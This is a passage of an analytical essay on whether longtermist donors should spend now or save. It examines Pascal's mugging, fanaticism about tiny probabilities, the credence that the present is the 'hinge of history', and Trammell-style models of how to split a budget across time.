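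Bostrom (2009) made the case against fanaticism with a story in *Pascal's mugging*. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back more money the next day. Pascal refuses an offer of ten times what is in the wallet, because he thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the mugger would repay that much. The mugger then offers 2,000 times what is in the wallet, but Pascal refuses again because he thinks the mugger is far less likely to keep so large a promise.

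The mugger now claims to have magical powers that can give Pascal any finite amount of happiness. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has these powers and would keep any promise he made at one in 10 quadrillion. The 10 livres in the wallet are worth one happy day to him. When the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days, the expected gain is 100 days, compared with the one day he would give up. Pascal values every day equally and is not averse to risk, so he hands over the wallet.

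The mugger's powers are finite, so the problem does not come from the mathematics of infinity. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's earlier version, described in the EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging*, the mugger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people. Dylan Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* also removes the magic. A stranger in a pub asks Pascal to buy him a pint, and his argument relies only on plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday action affects it. This argument is much closer to what a donor hears from someone raising money to prevent extinction.

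### Three different probabilities

People who call the hinge wager a mugging may have in mind the prior probability of the hinge hypothesis, a donor's credence in it after looking at the evidence, or the chance that one donor's money changes the outcome.

MacAskill's prior can be as low as one in a million trillion, which he compares to dealing three royal flushes in a row. That probability is a hundred times lower than the probability of the mugger's story. But strong evidence can overcome a tiny prior. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a prior probability of one in 10^68, yet someone who has just dealt the pack face up should be nearly certain of the order they see. A tiny prior is therefore a reason to demand strong evidence, but it is a reason to refuse the wager only if the credence remains tiny after taking the evidence into account.

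In 2019, after considering the evidence, MacAskill put the probability that the present is pivotal at 0.1% to 1%. That is far higher than the chances in Pascal's mugging, and people take precautions against much smaller risks. If a government learned of a 0.1% chance of a nuclear accident next year, it would not be fanatical to inspect the reactor.

The chance that one donor prevents an existential catastrophe is far smaller. Suppose that, if now is the hinge, a donation has a one in a billion chance of preventing one. At a credence of 0.1% that now is the hinge, the overall chance is one in a trillion, and at 1% it is one in 100 billion.

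Estimates for actual causes are in a similar range or lower. In *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, Kosonen (2022) calculates that giving $10,000 lowers the chance of extinction this century by about one in 10 billion if the money goes to AI safety, one in 50 trillion if it goes to pandemic prevention, and one in 33,000 trillion if it goes to asteroid detection. The asteroid figure is less than a third of the probability that Pascal gave the mugger, yet few people would call it fanatical to look for asteroids.

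Defenders of work on preventing extinction often compare it to ordinary prudence. The essay *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* notes that people routinely insure against or try to prevent one-in-a-million risks, and concludes that risks at least that probable should not raise worries about Pascal's mugging. A similar argument on the EA Forum uses voting as the comparison. A voter may have, say, a one in 10 million chance of deciding an election, and most people do not think it irrational to vote for the sake of the country.

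These comparisons work well for a credence of 0.1% but poorly for a one in a trillion chance of making a difference, which is a million times smaller than one in a million. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, argues more carefully that it is difficult to find a view about tiny probabilities that counts against mainstream long-term projects without also counting against seat belts, voting and safer nuclear reactors. But because all these views are so controversial, Kokotajlo also thinks it is naive to say that preventing extinction should come before everything else even if the chance of success is one in a quadrillion.

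### One donor or everyone together

Kosonen imagines an asteroid heading for the Earth and a large number of defences, each cheap to launch and very unlikely to work. People who ignore tiny chances would launch none of them, even if launching them all would almost certainly save everyone. Donors are in a similar position. Kosonen estimates that $1 billion spent on AI safety would lower the chance of extinction by at least one in 100,000. This assumes, conservatively, that AI has a 0.1% chance of causing extinction within 100 years and that the money would cut that risk by a hundredth. A billion dollars is 100,000 donations of $10,000, so each donation would lower the chance of extinction by at least one in 10 billion on average.

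A reader of a summary of Kosonen's paper objected that donors cannot choose for one another. If one donor keeps their money, the rest will still give, so each donor controls only the one in 10 billion chance. Kosonen discusses two possible answers. Rule utilitarians think people should follow the rules that would have the best results if everyone followed them, and a rule of ignoring tiny chances would let the asteroid hit. Evidential decision theorists treat their choice as evidence of what similar people will choose. The reader doubted that this evidence would make enough difference unless the universe contains a vast number of people whose choices match the donor's.

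Consequentialists usually give a simpler answer. Each contribution might tip the total past some threshold, and they say this small chance is worth enough to justify contributing. Hedden argues in *Consequentialism and Collective Action* that this answer fails in some cases, such as those involving infinite values. It doesn't help here anyway, because someone who ignores tiny chances will also ignore this one.

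There is still a good reason to judge donors together, because it is hard to see why splitting the same money among more people should change whether it is worth giving. A foundation that gives $1 billion makes a single choice with a one in 100,000 chance of preventing extinction. If 100,000 people give $10,000 each instead, each person's choice has a one in 10 billion chance. If the first chance is worth taking and the second is not, the foundation should give and the small donors should not, even though each dollar does the same amount of good.

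But judging donors together does not remove the doubt about the hinge. However many people give, the chance that their money was needed now cannot exceed their credence that now is the hinge. Drivers face largely separate risks, so if millions wear seat belts, the belts will almost certainly save some lives. But donors who spend because now may be the hinge are all betting on the same fact. If their credence is 0.1%, there is a 99.9% chance that the bet fails for all of them.

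One of Wilkinson's arguments is weaker when applied to the hinge of history. The philosopher Bradley Monton objected that people live only once and make too few decisions for their long shots to average out. Wilkinson replied that how well the world goes depends on countless decisions by many people, and that over enough decisions even fanatical choices will produce good results overall. But there is only one hinge of history, so donors cannot expect their losses on it to average out unless they count it alongside many unrelated gambles.

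Kosonen shows how badly a long series of gambles can go. Satan offers to toss a coin for humanity. If it lands heads, he will create an enormous number of happy planets. If it lands tails, everyone on Earth will suffer excruciating pain for fifty years, and then he will return with the same offer. The chance that any of 20 million tosses lands heads is one in a googolplex (10^(10^100)), but the prize is so large that accepting always has the higher expected value. People who maximise expected value will keep accepting, and will almost certainly suffer for a billion years.

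For donors as a group, then, the credence that the present is pivotal is the number that most needs defending. A chance of 0.1% to 1% is low, but well within the range of risks that people sensibly act on.

### Why fanaticism is hard to reject

Supporters of the wager might prefer to reject fanaticism altogether if the wager needs only moderately small probabilities, but *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows why that is difficult. In its example, you are on your deathbed, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives you ten years with a probability of 99.9%. He then keeps offering trades, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them you hold a ticket for 10^50,000 years that has less than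 one chance in 10^21 of working, and you die that night.

There are only three ways to respond. On a *reckless* theory, which is nearly the same as a fanatical one, the whole series of trades is worth making. On a *timid* theory, at least one trade is not worth making, because at some point no increase in the prize, however large, can make up for a slight fall in its probability. The third response is to give up transitivity, the principle that if one thing is better than a second and the second is better than a third, the first is better than the third. Each ticket can then be better than the one before, even though the last is not better than the first.

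The ticket's chance of working falls to 1% after about 4,600 trades, 0.1% after about 6,900, and one in a trillion after about 27,600. A donor who would act on a 0.1% chance but not on one in a trillion must refuse some trade in between, even though it looks just as good as the trades they accepted.

Timid people might say that the prize was already so large that even a slight fall in its probability was a serious loss. Beckstead and Thomas answer with a raffle. Suppose a ticket has a 10% chance of winning, and a win saves 1,000 lives. The prize is then changed so that a win saves 10,000 lives 99% of the time and 999 the rest of the time. This looks like a great improvement, since a win almost certainly saves ten times as many people and at worst saves one fewer. Suppose 999 more changes follow, each multiplying the larger number by ten and reducing the smaller by one. The raffle then has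 a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1003 people and otherwise saves nobody. Anyone who thinks the original 10% chance of saving 1,000 was at least as good has to deny that one of these changes is an improvement.

Wilkinson goes further and argues that people should accept fanaticism. He assumes that the value of an outcome is the total value of all the lives in it, but does not assume that people should maximise expected value. He begins with a chain of trades like the devil's and admits that someone may find it easier to reject a trade than to become a fanatic. He then argues that rejecting fanaticism has worse consequences.

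Suppose someone thinks that saving 1,000 people for certain is at least as good as a one in a trillion chance of saving any number of people, however large, but doesn't think the same about saving one person for certain. Then there is some number N for which they think a one in a trillion chance of saving N people is better than saving one for certain. If both numbers are multiplied by 1,000, a one in a trillion chance of saving 1,000N people should be better than saving 1,000 for certain, which they have denied. Their ranking depends on the scale of the choice even though its structure has not changed.

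If they would say the same about one person, and about any smaller benefit, they avoid that problem but face another. There must be two probabilities between one in a trillion and certainty, arbitrarily close together, such that the most trivial benefit at the higher probability is at least as good as the greatest benefit at the lower one. People can rarely estimate probabilities precisely enough to know which side of such a threshold they are on.

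Wilkinson's other arguments concern facts unrelated to the choice. Someone who cares about the total value of the world is uncertain about much of it, including how good life was in ancient Egypt. Suppose this person must choose between a sure benefit and a long shot at a larger one. The sure benefit lifts the world's total value above a given level only if the total was already just below it. If the uncertainty about Egypt is wide enough, that is less likely than the long shot paying off. With a large enough prize, the long shot then gives a better chance of reaching any given level. Even people who reject expected value usually accept that such an option is better. They would therefore have to choose the long shot because they don't know what happened in Egypt, even though they might refuse it if they did know.

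Wilkinson adds that scholars could in principle settle a question like this, and uses the ancient Indus Valley as his example. A person who rejects fanaticism may know that they would think the long shot no better than the sure benefit whatever the scholars found, yet have to say that it is better until the research is done. He finds this deeply irrational.

Wilkinson reports the philosopher Christian Tarsney's argument that people are uncertain enough about the universe, such as how many inhabited planets it contains, to justify many gambles with odds as long as one in a billion, and probably longer. If Tarsney is right, a donor considering the wager might have to accept long odds without being a fanatic or even believing in expected value.

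Fanatics also face a version of the Indus Valley problem. Suppose a game yields 2 units of value with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on without end. Its expected value is infinite, so someone who maximizes expected value would swap any prize they won for another chance to play. Given two such games, they know they will prefer the first to whatever prize the second yields. But the games are identical, so the first cannot be better. Beckstead and Thomas show that any fanatical theory leads to games like this, even if it isn't based on expected value. Kosonen's thesis likewise presents one argument for fanaticism from such principles and another against it.

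Fanaticism also makes any chance of an infinite good better than any finite good. Wilkinson describes a donor who can give $2,000 to a malaria charity and certainly save a life, or fund research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter that will be common in the distant future. The research has a minute chance of allowing infinitely many happy lives. A fanatic should fund the research, and Wilkinson accepts this. Donors who use fanaticism to justify spending on AI safety or pandemics would therefore have to abandon those causes for something like positronium research.

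People who doubt fanaticism may still end up acting fanatically. Beckstead and Thomas argue that people who weigh rival moral theories by expected utility will do so if they give fanatical theories any credence, because the stakes are so large under those theories. A donor who wants to avoid this needs another way of handling moral uncertainty.

### What it would take to block the wager

Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever the stakes. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon put the cutoff at one in 10,000 because that was the chance that a 56-year-old would die on a given day, a risk most people ignore. His contemporary Condorcet suggested one in 144,768 for a similar reason. Monton thinks the choice of cutoff is subjective, within reason.

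Whether a risk falls below a simple cutoff depends on how people describe it. The chance that an asteroid will destroy humanity on 4 January 2055 is below any reasonable cutoff, but the chance that some pandemic will do so this century may be well above it. Beckstead and Thomas discuss a better version, which ranks all possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores both extremes except to break ties. It still has implausible results near the cutoff, where a chance of saving one person can be at least as good as a very slightly smaller chance of creating 10^80 happy lives. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise version leads either to verdicts much like the fanatic's or to circular preferences. Kosonen adds that people who ignore small probabilities may be vulnerable to a series of trades that guarantees a loss.

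Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* gives a different reason to ignore some probabilities. Evidence is often too coarse to determine how unlikely a very improbable outcome is, so rounding down to zero may be the best reading of the evidence. This reasoning fits Pascal's guess about the mugger, which rested on almost no evidence, better than it fits a donation's effect, because a donor can estimate what $1 billion would achieve and scale that down to the size of the donation.

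Under either historical cutoff, a donor could act on a credence of 1% or 0.1%, but not on a prior of one in a million trillion. Mogensen's corrected prior of about one in 77,000 falls below Buffon's cutoff but above Condorcet's.

If donors apply a cutoff to their own chance of making a difference, it rules out the wager however likely they think it is that the present is pivotal, but it also rules out saving. Suppose a donor's money has a one in a billion chance of making the difference at a hinge now. If saved, it has a 1.8% chance of lasting 200 years and growing 17,000-fold, which would raise its chance of making the difference to about one in 59,000 if its effect grows in proportion. Even if the hinge is certain to come then, the overall chance that the savings make the difference is only about one in 3 million. A donor who ignores such small chances should buy malaria nets instead.

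There is also a strong case for applying the cutoff to how well the world goes instead of to one person's contribution. Kosonen argues that extinction falls between the extremes of the possible outcomes, because there is a real chance of a better future and a real chance of a worse one, in which suffering outweighs everything good. If humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, a donation that raises that chance by one in a trillion changes the middle of the range, where the better version of the cutoff excludes nothing.

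Another way to avoid fanaticism is to hold that value has an upper limit. If the devil's ticket is already worth nearly as much as anything could be, multiplying the years by ten adds almost nothing. Beckstead and Thomas show how this goes wrong. Suppose 10^10 years of happy life is close to the limit, and you have to choose between two gambles on a coin toss. The first gives you 10^10 years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives you 10^80 years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. Someone who believes in the limit should choose the first gamble, to avoid one extra second of misery.

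A limit on the value of the whole world has stranger effects, and it replaces some bets on long shots with others. If enough good things have happened in distant galaxies, helping hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty might be worth almost nothing. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians are nearly sure that the past was wonderful. Its citizens can either help everyone alive or choose a policy that helps only a few people, and only if a wild conspiracy theory about a terrible past is true. If the past was wonderful, the world is already near the limit and helping people adds little value, so the citizens may have to bet on the conspiracy theory.

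Whether a limit blocks the hinge wager depends on how low it is and on what the donor would do instead. If the alternative is malaria nets, even quite a low limit may not block the wager. Kosonen calculates that $10,000 spent on nets would save about 2.5 lives. Spending it on AI safety would save more lives in expectation even if humanity lasted only another 265 years, assuming a population of 11 billion. For asteroid detection to save more than nets, humanity would have to last well over a million years.

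Spending now is harder to justify when the alternative is saving. In the earlier version of Thorstad's model, where a donor who waits a century can cut the risk by a fraction ten times as large, the threshold credence for spending now was about 0.35%. That calculation counted every century humanity might survive. If only the first 100 centuries count, the threshold rises to about 26%, and a donor with a credence of 1% or 0.1% should save. If the first 10,000 centuries (a million years) count, the threshold is only about 0.55%, so a donor with a credence of 1% should still spend.

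A donor could also accept unlimited value but be averse to risk. In the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, people replace each probability with a weight that reflects their attitude to risk. A cautious person might square the probability, so that a 10% chance of a prize counts as 1%. Beckstead and Thomas point out that such a person is still a fanatic in theory, since a large enough prize makes up for any weight above zero. But caution can matter a great deal in practice. In the earlier example, where spending gains 100 units if now is the hinge and saving gains 2 if it is not, squaring the probabilities raises the threshold for spending from just under 2% to about 12%.

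This assumes that saving is the safer option, which is often false. If the 2 units stand for a 2% chance of 100 units, because the savings will probably be lost, then both options offer a small chance of the same gain. A cautious donor should choose whichever is more likely to succeed, and the threshold returns to just under 2%.

The table shows how large A must be, as a multiple of B, for spending to be the better choice under each rule. The third row is for a donation with a one in a billion chance of making a difference if now is the hinge.

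| Rule | Credence of 1% | Credence of 0.1% | Prior of one in a million trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 99 | 999 | A million trillion |
| Cutoff of one in 10,000 for the hinge hypothesis | 99 | 999 | No ratio is enough |
| Cutoff of one in 10,000 for one donor's effect (also rules out saving) | No ratio is enough | No ratio is enough | No ratio is enough |
| Limit on value that keeps A below 500 times B | 99 | No ratio is enough | No ratio is enough |
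| Squared probabilities, if saving is the safer bet | About 9,800 | About a million | About 10^36 |

Risk aversion can even strengthen the case for preventing extinction if donors apply it to the world instead of to their own contribution. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of a good future. A risk-averse donor might square that chance, giving it a weight of 0.64. A tiny increase in the chance then raises the weight by 1.6 times as much, so the donor values the increase 60% more than someone who maximises expected value. If the same donor instead squares their own one in a trillion chance of making a difference, the result is one in a trillion trillion and the donation looks worthless. A donor who wants the future to go well has more reason to use the first method, because the second mostly protects them against the risk that their own donation achieves nothing.

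### When high stakes are a warning

Pascal refused the offer of 2,000 times his money because he found larger promises harder to believe. Once the mugger claimed to have magic powers, Pascal gave every promise the same probability, however large, so the mugger could name a prize big enough to persuade him.

According to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*, the economist Robin Hanson proposed turning the adjustment into a rule, the "leverage penalty", in a comment on Yudkowsky's original post. The more people's fates a person supposedly controls, the less likely it is that they really do. If one person decides what happens to N people, a random member of the group has only about a one in N chance of being that person. The penalty cancels the stakes, so the mugger gains nothing by promising or threatening more.

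MacAskill's base-rate argument has a similar effect, because his prior is a million divided by N, where N is the number of people still to come. Multiplying this prior by the N lives at stake gives a million, however large the future is. A donation with a one in a billion chance of changing the outcome would then save a thousandth of a life in expectation, far less than the same money would save through malaria nets.

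Only very strong evidence would raise that figure much. Evidence that favours the hypothesis by a factor of 100 would turn a prior of one in a million trillion into a credence of one in 10 quadrillion, the probability that Pascal gave the mugger. At that credence, the donation would save a tenth of a life in expectation, so a donor who starts from this prior and has no better evidence can refuse the wager without any special rule for tiny probabilities. To reach a credence of 0.1%, they would need evidence that favours the hypothesis by a factor of a quadrillion.

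Yudkowsky objected that the penalty could make people dismiss hypotheses that are probable enough to take seriously. An astronomer might measure an asteroid on course to destroy humanity and be the only person able to raise the alarm. If a trillion trillion future lives depend on the warning, the penalty makes the astronomer's prior chance of being in this position about one in a trillion trillion. The astronomer would have to keep assuming there was a mistake long after the measurements had convinced everyone else.

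The penalty also works less well for extinction than for the mugger's promises. It compares the person with everyone whose fate they might decide, but most of the people at stake in an extinction will exist only if someone prevents it. Mogensen's much higher prior takes this into account. Evidence with a Bayes factor of 100 would raise that prior from one in 77,000 to about 0.13%, which is within MacAskill's 2019 range.

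MacAskill suspects that people who conclude they are at the hinge of history have probably reasoned badly, and this suspicion does not depend on any particular penalty. Beckstead and Thomas note that when the stakes are enormous and a decision depends on tiny differences in probability, people naturally wonder whether the evidence is reliable or someone is tricking them. They suggest that such doubts may partly explain why fanatical choices seem wrong, even in imaginary cases where the probabilities are known with certainty.

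A donor's most serious mistake would be to support a project that makes matters worse. Suppose a project is 99% likely to lower the risk of catastrophe by one in a trillion and 1% likely to raise it by 200 in a trillion. On average, it raises the risk by about one in a trillion. The more people who might one day live, the greater the expected harm, so checking whether a project could raise the risk matters more than estimating the number of future people.

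## How much to spend now and how much to keep

A foundation with $100 million can spend $6 million this year and keep the rest. The threshold credence suits an all-or-nothing choice, where a donor spends everything if their credence is above it and otherwise saves everything. When a donor can divide the money, a small chance that now is the hinge may justify a somewhat larger budget this year, but nothing more drastic.

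Splitting the money between now and later makes sense because grants have diminishing returns. The best projects in any year can use only so much, and further grants go to weaker ones. If this year is ten times as influential as usual, a donor should spend more than usual, but only until the next dollar would do as much good if kept for an ordinary year.

### Trammell's model

The model Delaney recommended comes from Trammell's *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (2020). Trammell concludes that patient donors should invest most of their resources in most circumstances. In the basic version, as MacAskill describes it, the good a donor does at a given time depends on how much they spend, how fast returns diminish, and how influential that time is.

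Spending x at a time with influence I does I × u(x) units of good, where u(x) = x^(1−η)/(1−η), or ln x if η is 1. η measures how fast returns diminish. If η is 0, every dollar does the same amount of good. If η is 0.5, it takes four times as much money to do twice as much good. If η is 1, returns are logarithmic, so every doubling of spending adds the same amount of good.

The model also includes a discount rate, δ, which is roughly the yearly chance that a catastrophe or the loss of the fund makes saved money useless. The rate need not include a preference for doing good sooner for its own sake.

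Suppose influence never changes and investments earn r a year. *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate*, by Michael Dickens, gives the best plan, which goes back to work by Frank Ramsey in 1928. At time t, the donor should spend at a yearly rate, as a share of the original fund, of

c(t) = [(rη − r + δ)/η] × e^((r − δ)t/η).

The part in square brackets is the starting rate, and the rest shows how spending grows or shrinks over time. If r is 5% and δ is 1%, the donor should start by spending 1% a year if η is 1, and 3% if η is 2. If η is 0.8 or less, there is no best plan, because waiting longer is always better.

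With logarithmic returns to spending, the starting rate is δ, whatever the return on investments. Multiplying later spending by ten adds the same amount of good whether the donor would otherwise have spent $1 million or $100 million, so higher investment returns make the future better but give no extra reason to save.

In the interview *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’...* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020), Trammell offered the rule of thumb that, at a typical time, patient donors as a group should spend 1% of their assets a year if the discount rate is 1%. A donor who thinks the present may be pivotal needs a version of this rule that allows for influence changing over time.

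### A budget for an uncertain hinge

Suppose a donor's fund has to cover 100 periods, starting with the present one, and returns are logarithmic. Each period's share of today's fund should then be proportional to its expected influence. If every period has an influence of 1, each should get 1%. Now suppose the donor has a 5% credence that the present has an influence of 100, and a 95% credence that it has an influence of 1. The present's expected influence is 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 1 = 5.95, so it should get 5.95/(5.95 + 99), or about 5.7%.

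The table shows the present share for other credences and for other levels of influence if now is the hinge.

| Credence that now is the hinge | Influence of 10 | Influence of 100 | Influence of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 1.1% | 2.0% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 2.0% | 10% |
| 5% | 1.4% | 5.7% | 34% |
| 30% | 3.6% | 24% | 75% |

If the credence that the present is pivotal is 0.1%, the bottom of MacAskill's 2019 range, the hinge wager barely changes the budget unless a pivotal present would be about 1,000 times as influential as other times. Even a donor who was certain that the present was 100 times as influential as each of the other 99 periods should spend only about half the fund, because those periods together would matter almost as much.

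This model also shows the loss in expected good from acting as if the hinge hypothesis were certain. A donor who does so spends half the fund, while one who ignores the hypothesis spends 1%. At a credence of 5%, treating the hypothesis as certain is as bad as following the best plan with 38% less money, while ignoring it is as bad as having 5% less. At a credence of 30%, ignoring it is worse, and is like having 42% less money, compared with 14% less for treating it as certain.

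The example assumes that if the hinge is not now, it never comes. Suppose instead that exactly one of the 100 periods is the hinge, and that the donor spreads the remaining 95% of their credence evenly over the other 99. Each later period then has an expected influence of about 1.95, and the present share falls from 5.7% to 3%.

With logarithmic returns, donors should spend the same share now whether or not their successors will be able to recognise the hinge. Successors who can recognise it will put more of the fund into it. Like a higher return on investments, this adds the same amount of good however much the donor has saved.

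### When returns are not logarithmic

The result depends heavily on η, which measures how fast returns diminish. If money does not grow, each period's share should be proportional to its expected influence raised to the power 1/η. In the example with a 5% credence and no later hinge, the present's share is 2.4% if η is 2, 5.7% if η is 1, and 26% if η is 0.5.

If returns are constant, everything should go to the best period. Without growth, that is the present, because a unit spent now is worth 5.95, compared with 1 later. If the fund grows by more than about 1.8% per period, it will be over 5.95 times as large by the last period, so the donor should save everything until then. A tiny change in the expected return can therefore move the whole fund from the first period to the last. The large gains from saving in the earlier examples and the simple threshold credence both relied on constant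 returns.

Fixed costs favour large, irregular grants. Suppose a worthwhile project costs 10% of the fund, and spending less than that achieves nothing. Spreading the money evenly over 100 periods would achieve nothing. If the fund doesn't grow, the donor can pay for ten projects and should fund one in each of the ten periods with the most expected influence. The donor would spend 10% now if the present is one of those ten, and otherwise nothing.

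MacAskill wrote that if some later time will be more influential than the present, the most obvious thing to do is to invest, and that almost nobody was taking this seriously. In a 2019 discussion with him, Carl Shulman thought this overstated the case, because diminishing returns favour spending something in every period. With logarithmic returns, a time with ten times the influence should get ten times the spending rather than all the money.

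Shulman also pointed out that effective altruists were already saving most of what they had. Large donors such as the foundation Good Ventures were investing the vast majority of their money. Small donors held most of their wealth as future earnings and weren't borrowing against it. He thought the movement, counting people who had yet to join, might be spending 1% or 2% of its resources a year, or less.

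MacAskill replied that he had not meant people should leave everything to the future. He endorsed a mixed strategy, with a significant share of longtermists' effort going to near-term work and some going to work that would bring benefits much later. He agreed that the movement was mostly investing, but thought this was mainly because donors lacked the capacity to manage more spending and found it strange to borrow to give. He also doubted that returns always diminish, because most projects have fixed costs and economies of scale. Returns therefore tend to rise at first and fall later, which favours spending less evenly over time.

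Diminishing returns easily justify a mixed strategy, but recommending one gives little guidance without the proportions. Spending 2% now and spending 50% now are both mixed strategies, and in the example they would be right for credences of about 1% and 99% respectively.

### One donor's share of a common budget

A budget like the 5.7% in the example applies to the combined money of everyone who shares the donor's aims. If like-minded donors have $10 billion between them, they should spend about $570 million in this period. A donor with $1 million should give all of it now if the others plan to spend $400 million, because the total will still be too low, and save all of it if they plan to spend $800 million. Shulman noted that giving everything now can make sense for someone whose money is small compared with the total.

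Small donors therefore face a yes-or-no choice again, but their threshold depends on what others do. If the others will spend 2% of their assets now and spread the rest evenly over later periods, a small donor should spend if their credence that now is the hinge is above about 1%. The threshold rises to about 4% if the others will spend 5%, and to about 10% if they will spend 10%. If everyone else acts as though now is certainly the hinge and spends half their money, a small donor should join them only if they are at least 99% sure.

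Trammell told Wiblin and colleagues that giving a fixed percentage of one's income every year is "almost certainly wrong" for a similar reason. A donor who thinks the group is spending too slowly should give as much as possible now, even if that means postponing some retirement saving. A donor who thinks it is spending too fast should save. But a small donor's timing has no effect if a much larger funder spends an extra dollar for every dollar the donor saves.

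In 2020 Trammell estimated that effective altruists were spending about 5% of their assets a year. He counted roughly $10 billion held by Open Philanthropy (then the movement's largest funder), a few billion held by other rich donors, and the present value of pledges to give. He thought 5% was a little high, though he took seriously the arguments that the present was important. He also thought there was about a one in three chance that within five years he would decide he should have told people to save less.

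Donors who care equally about every year may share a cause with others who care less about later years. Suppose two donors have $100 million each. The impatient one spends 5% of their remaining money each year, which is $5 million in the first year. The patient one, with a discount rate of 0.5%, wants the two to spend only $1 million in total that year. The patient donor should therefore spend nothing until the impatient one holds only a tenth of their combined money, which takes about 44 years if their investments earn the same return. If the patient donor starts with $1 million and the impatient one with $199 million, the wait is about 150 years.

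In an online discussion of his argument, Trammell gave a similar estimate of about fifty years for two equally rich funders. For a donor who wants to increase human consumption in general, he suggested waiting perhaps 1,000 years, though the fund would probably not last that long.

The impatient donor may also spend even faster, knowing that the patient one will pay for later years. Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, finds that impatient donors have this kind of first-mover advantage. He also finds that patient donors with a smaller share of the total gain more, relative to what they have, by following their own discount rate instead of a higher one.

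Timing matters less when a single fund chooses its own spending rate. Irlam (2017), in *Effective Altruism Spending Strategies*, calculated that the best strategy does 19% to 29% better than spending at a constant rate, depending on the cause. This gain is worthwhile but much smaller than the differences donors often expect between causes.

### Estimating the discount rate

The 100 periods in the example could also represent a fund with no end date that has a 1% chance each year of becoming useless. If we weight each later year's influence by the chance that the fund lasts until then, the later years have a total influence of 99. A 5% credence that this year has an influence of 100 therefore again justifies spending 5.7% of the fund now. If the yearly risk is 5%, the later years' total influence is only 19, and the share to spend now rises to about 24%.

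Dickens estimated the main parts of the discount rate in 2020.

| Reason for discounting | Yearly rate |
|---|---|
| Extinction | 0.001% to 0.2% |
| AI makes money useless | 0.001% to 3% |
| Economic collapse | No estimate |
| Expropriation | 0% to 0.05% |
| Value drift in institutions | 0.5% |
| Changes in opportunities | −10% to 10% |

He put the total for institutions at 0.5% to 2.3%, leaving out changes in opportunities. The upper figures in the table add up to about 3.75%, which is higher than his total, apparently because the total uses a lower estimate for AI based on surveys of experts. He described all of these numbers as extremely preliminary guesses.

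The AI figure is also the most out of date. The 3% came from a forecast of a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2043 and the assumption that such AI would always make money useless. Dickens thought it likely that AI could instead put donors' savings to good use. A donor who now sees a 50% chance that AI will make money useless within ten years would put that risk alone at nearly 7% a year.

A high discount rate justifies less spending now if it will soon fall than if it is permanent. If the rate is 5% a year for the next 20 years and 0.5% afterwards, a donor with logarithmic returns and constant influence should spend only about 1.2% of the fund this year, compared with 5% if the 5% rate were permanent. This is because the fund has about a 37% chance of still being useful after 20 years, and it would then have a long time to do good.

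Changes in opportunities are the largest and least certain part of the estimate. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, estimated in 2013 that its most cost-effective charity needed about $3,500 to do as much good as saving a life. By 2019, its best charity needed about $440, after adjusting for inflation. Dickens warned against taking these estimates literally, but they suggest that donors can find better opportunities by waiting. For neglected causes, he thought people were learning so fast that the total discount rate was negative, which would mean postponing spending until the learning slowed.

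Dickens acknowledged that changes in opportunities do not really belong in a discount rate, because they affect how much good the money does, not whether it remains useful. In Trammell's model they are changes in influence, so a donor who also included them in the discount rate would count them twice.

Work to prevent extinction complicates the model further because it lowers the discount rate, which the basic model treats as fixed. The basic model therefore leaves out one effect of making the world safer today, which is that everyone's savings become more likely to be useful later.

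### Whether donors need the idea of a hinge

Roussos, Adler and colleagues (2025), in *When and What Is the "Hinge of History"?*, argue that strong action against existential risks does not depend on the present being the most critical moment in history. They assess seven definitions of the hinge, six drawn from philosophers, futurists and activists and one of their own based on decision theory. They check whether each definition puts human agency at the centre, helps people make decisions, and has implications for the use of resources. None fully meets all three criteria, and they recommend focusing on specific risks and decisions instead.

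The budget calculation largely supports them, because it depends only on the expected influence of each period the donor's money can reach. Suppose the present has an influence of 50, one later period has 100 and the other 98 have 1 each. The present should get about 20% of the fund, even though it is not the hinge. If the present has an influence of 1.1 and every other period has 1, the present is the hinge but should get only about 1.1%. A donor who is certain that the present has an influence of 5.95 should spend the same share now as one who has a 5% credence that it is 100 and a 95% credence that it is 1.

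The length of an influential period matters too. Suppose the discount rate is 1% and a donor has a 5% credence that influence will be 100 for some number of years, starting now, and then return to 1. If the period lasts one year, the donor should spend 5.7% of the fund this year. If it lasts 20 years, the donor should spend about 3.1% this year, but set aside more than half the fund for those 20 years. If it lasts 400 years, the donor should spend about 1% this year, the same as at an ordinary time.

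Trammell called the question of whether this is the most important century "kind of a red herring". Even if influence stayed high for the next 400 years, he would favour investing, since a fund could do far more in year 350. To justify spending most of the money now, a donor would have to think this year or decade is far more influential than later ones.

Expecting a crucial period soon also does not determine whether to spend now or save. *Patient vs urgent longtermism has little direct bearing on giving now vs later* tentatively recommends that both patient and urgent longtermists spend more, but it is slightly more favourable to saving by urgent ones. A donor who expects the crucial years to begin in 2035, for example, might have good reason to save until then.

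Influence also depends on who has the resources and whether those resources are money or work. MacAskill gives the example of a farmer in the Central African Republic who cannot reach the best opportunities of an influential time. He suggests comparing particular people at particular times, which would also help donors decide whom to entrust with their money. Trammell noted in 2020 that effective altruism had plenty of money but too few people with the right skills, so an hour of skilled work could be unusually valuable when a dollar was not. People also cannot save their working hours for another century, so they only need to know whether this is an especially good time within their own career.

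People who focus on specific risks, as Roussos and colleagues recommend, still need to compare the present with later times. A donor may be convinced that engineered pandemics are an urgent danger but not know whether $1 million would do more against them now or in ten years.

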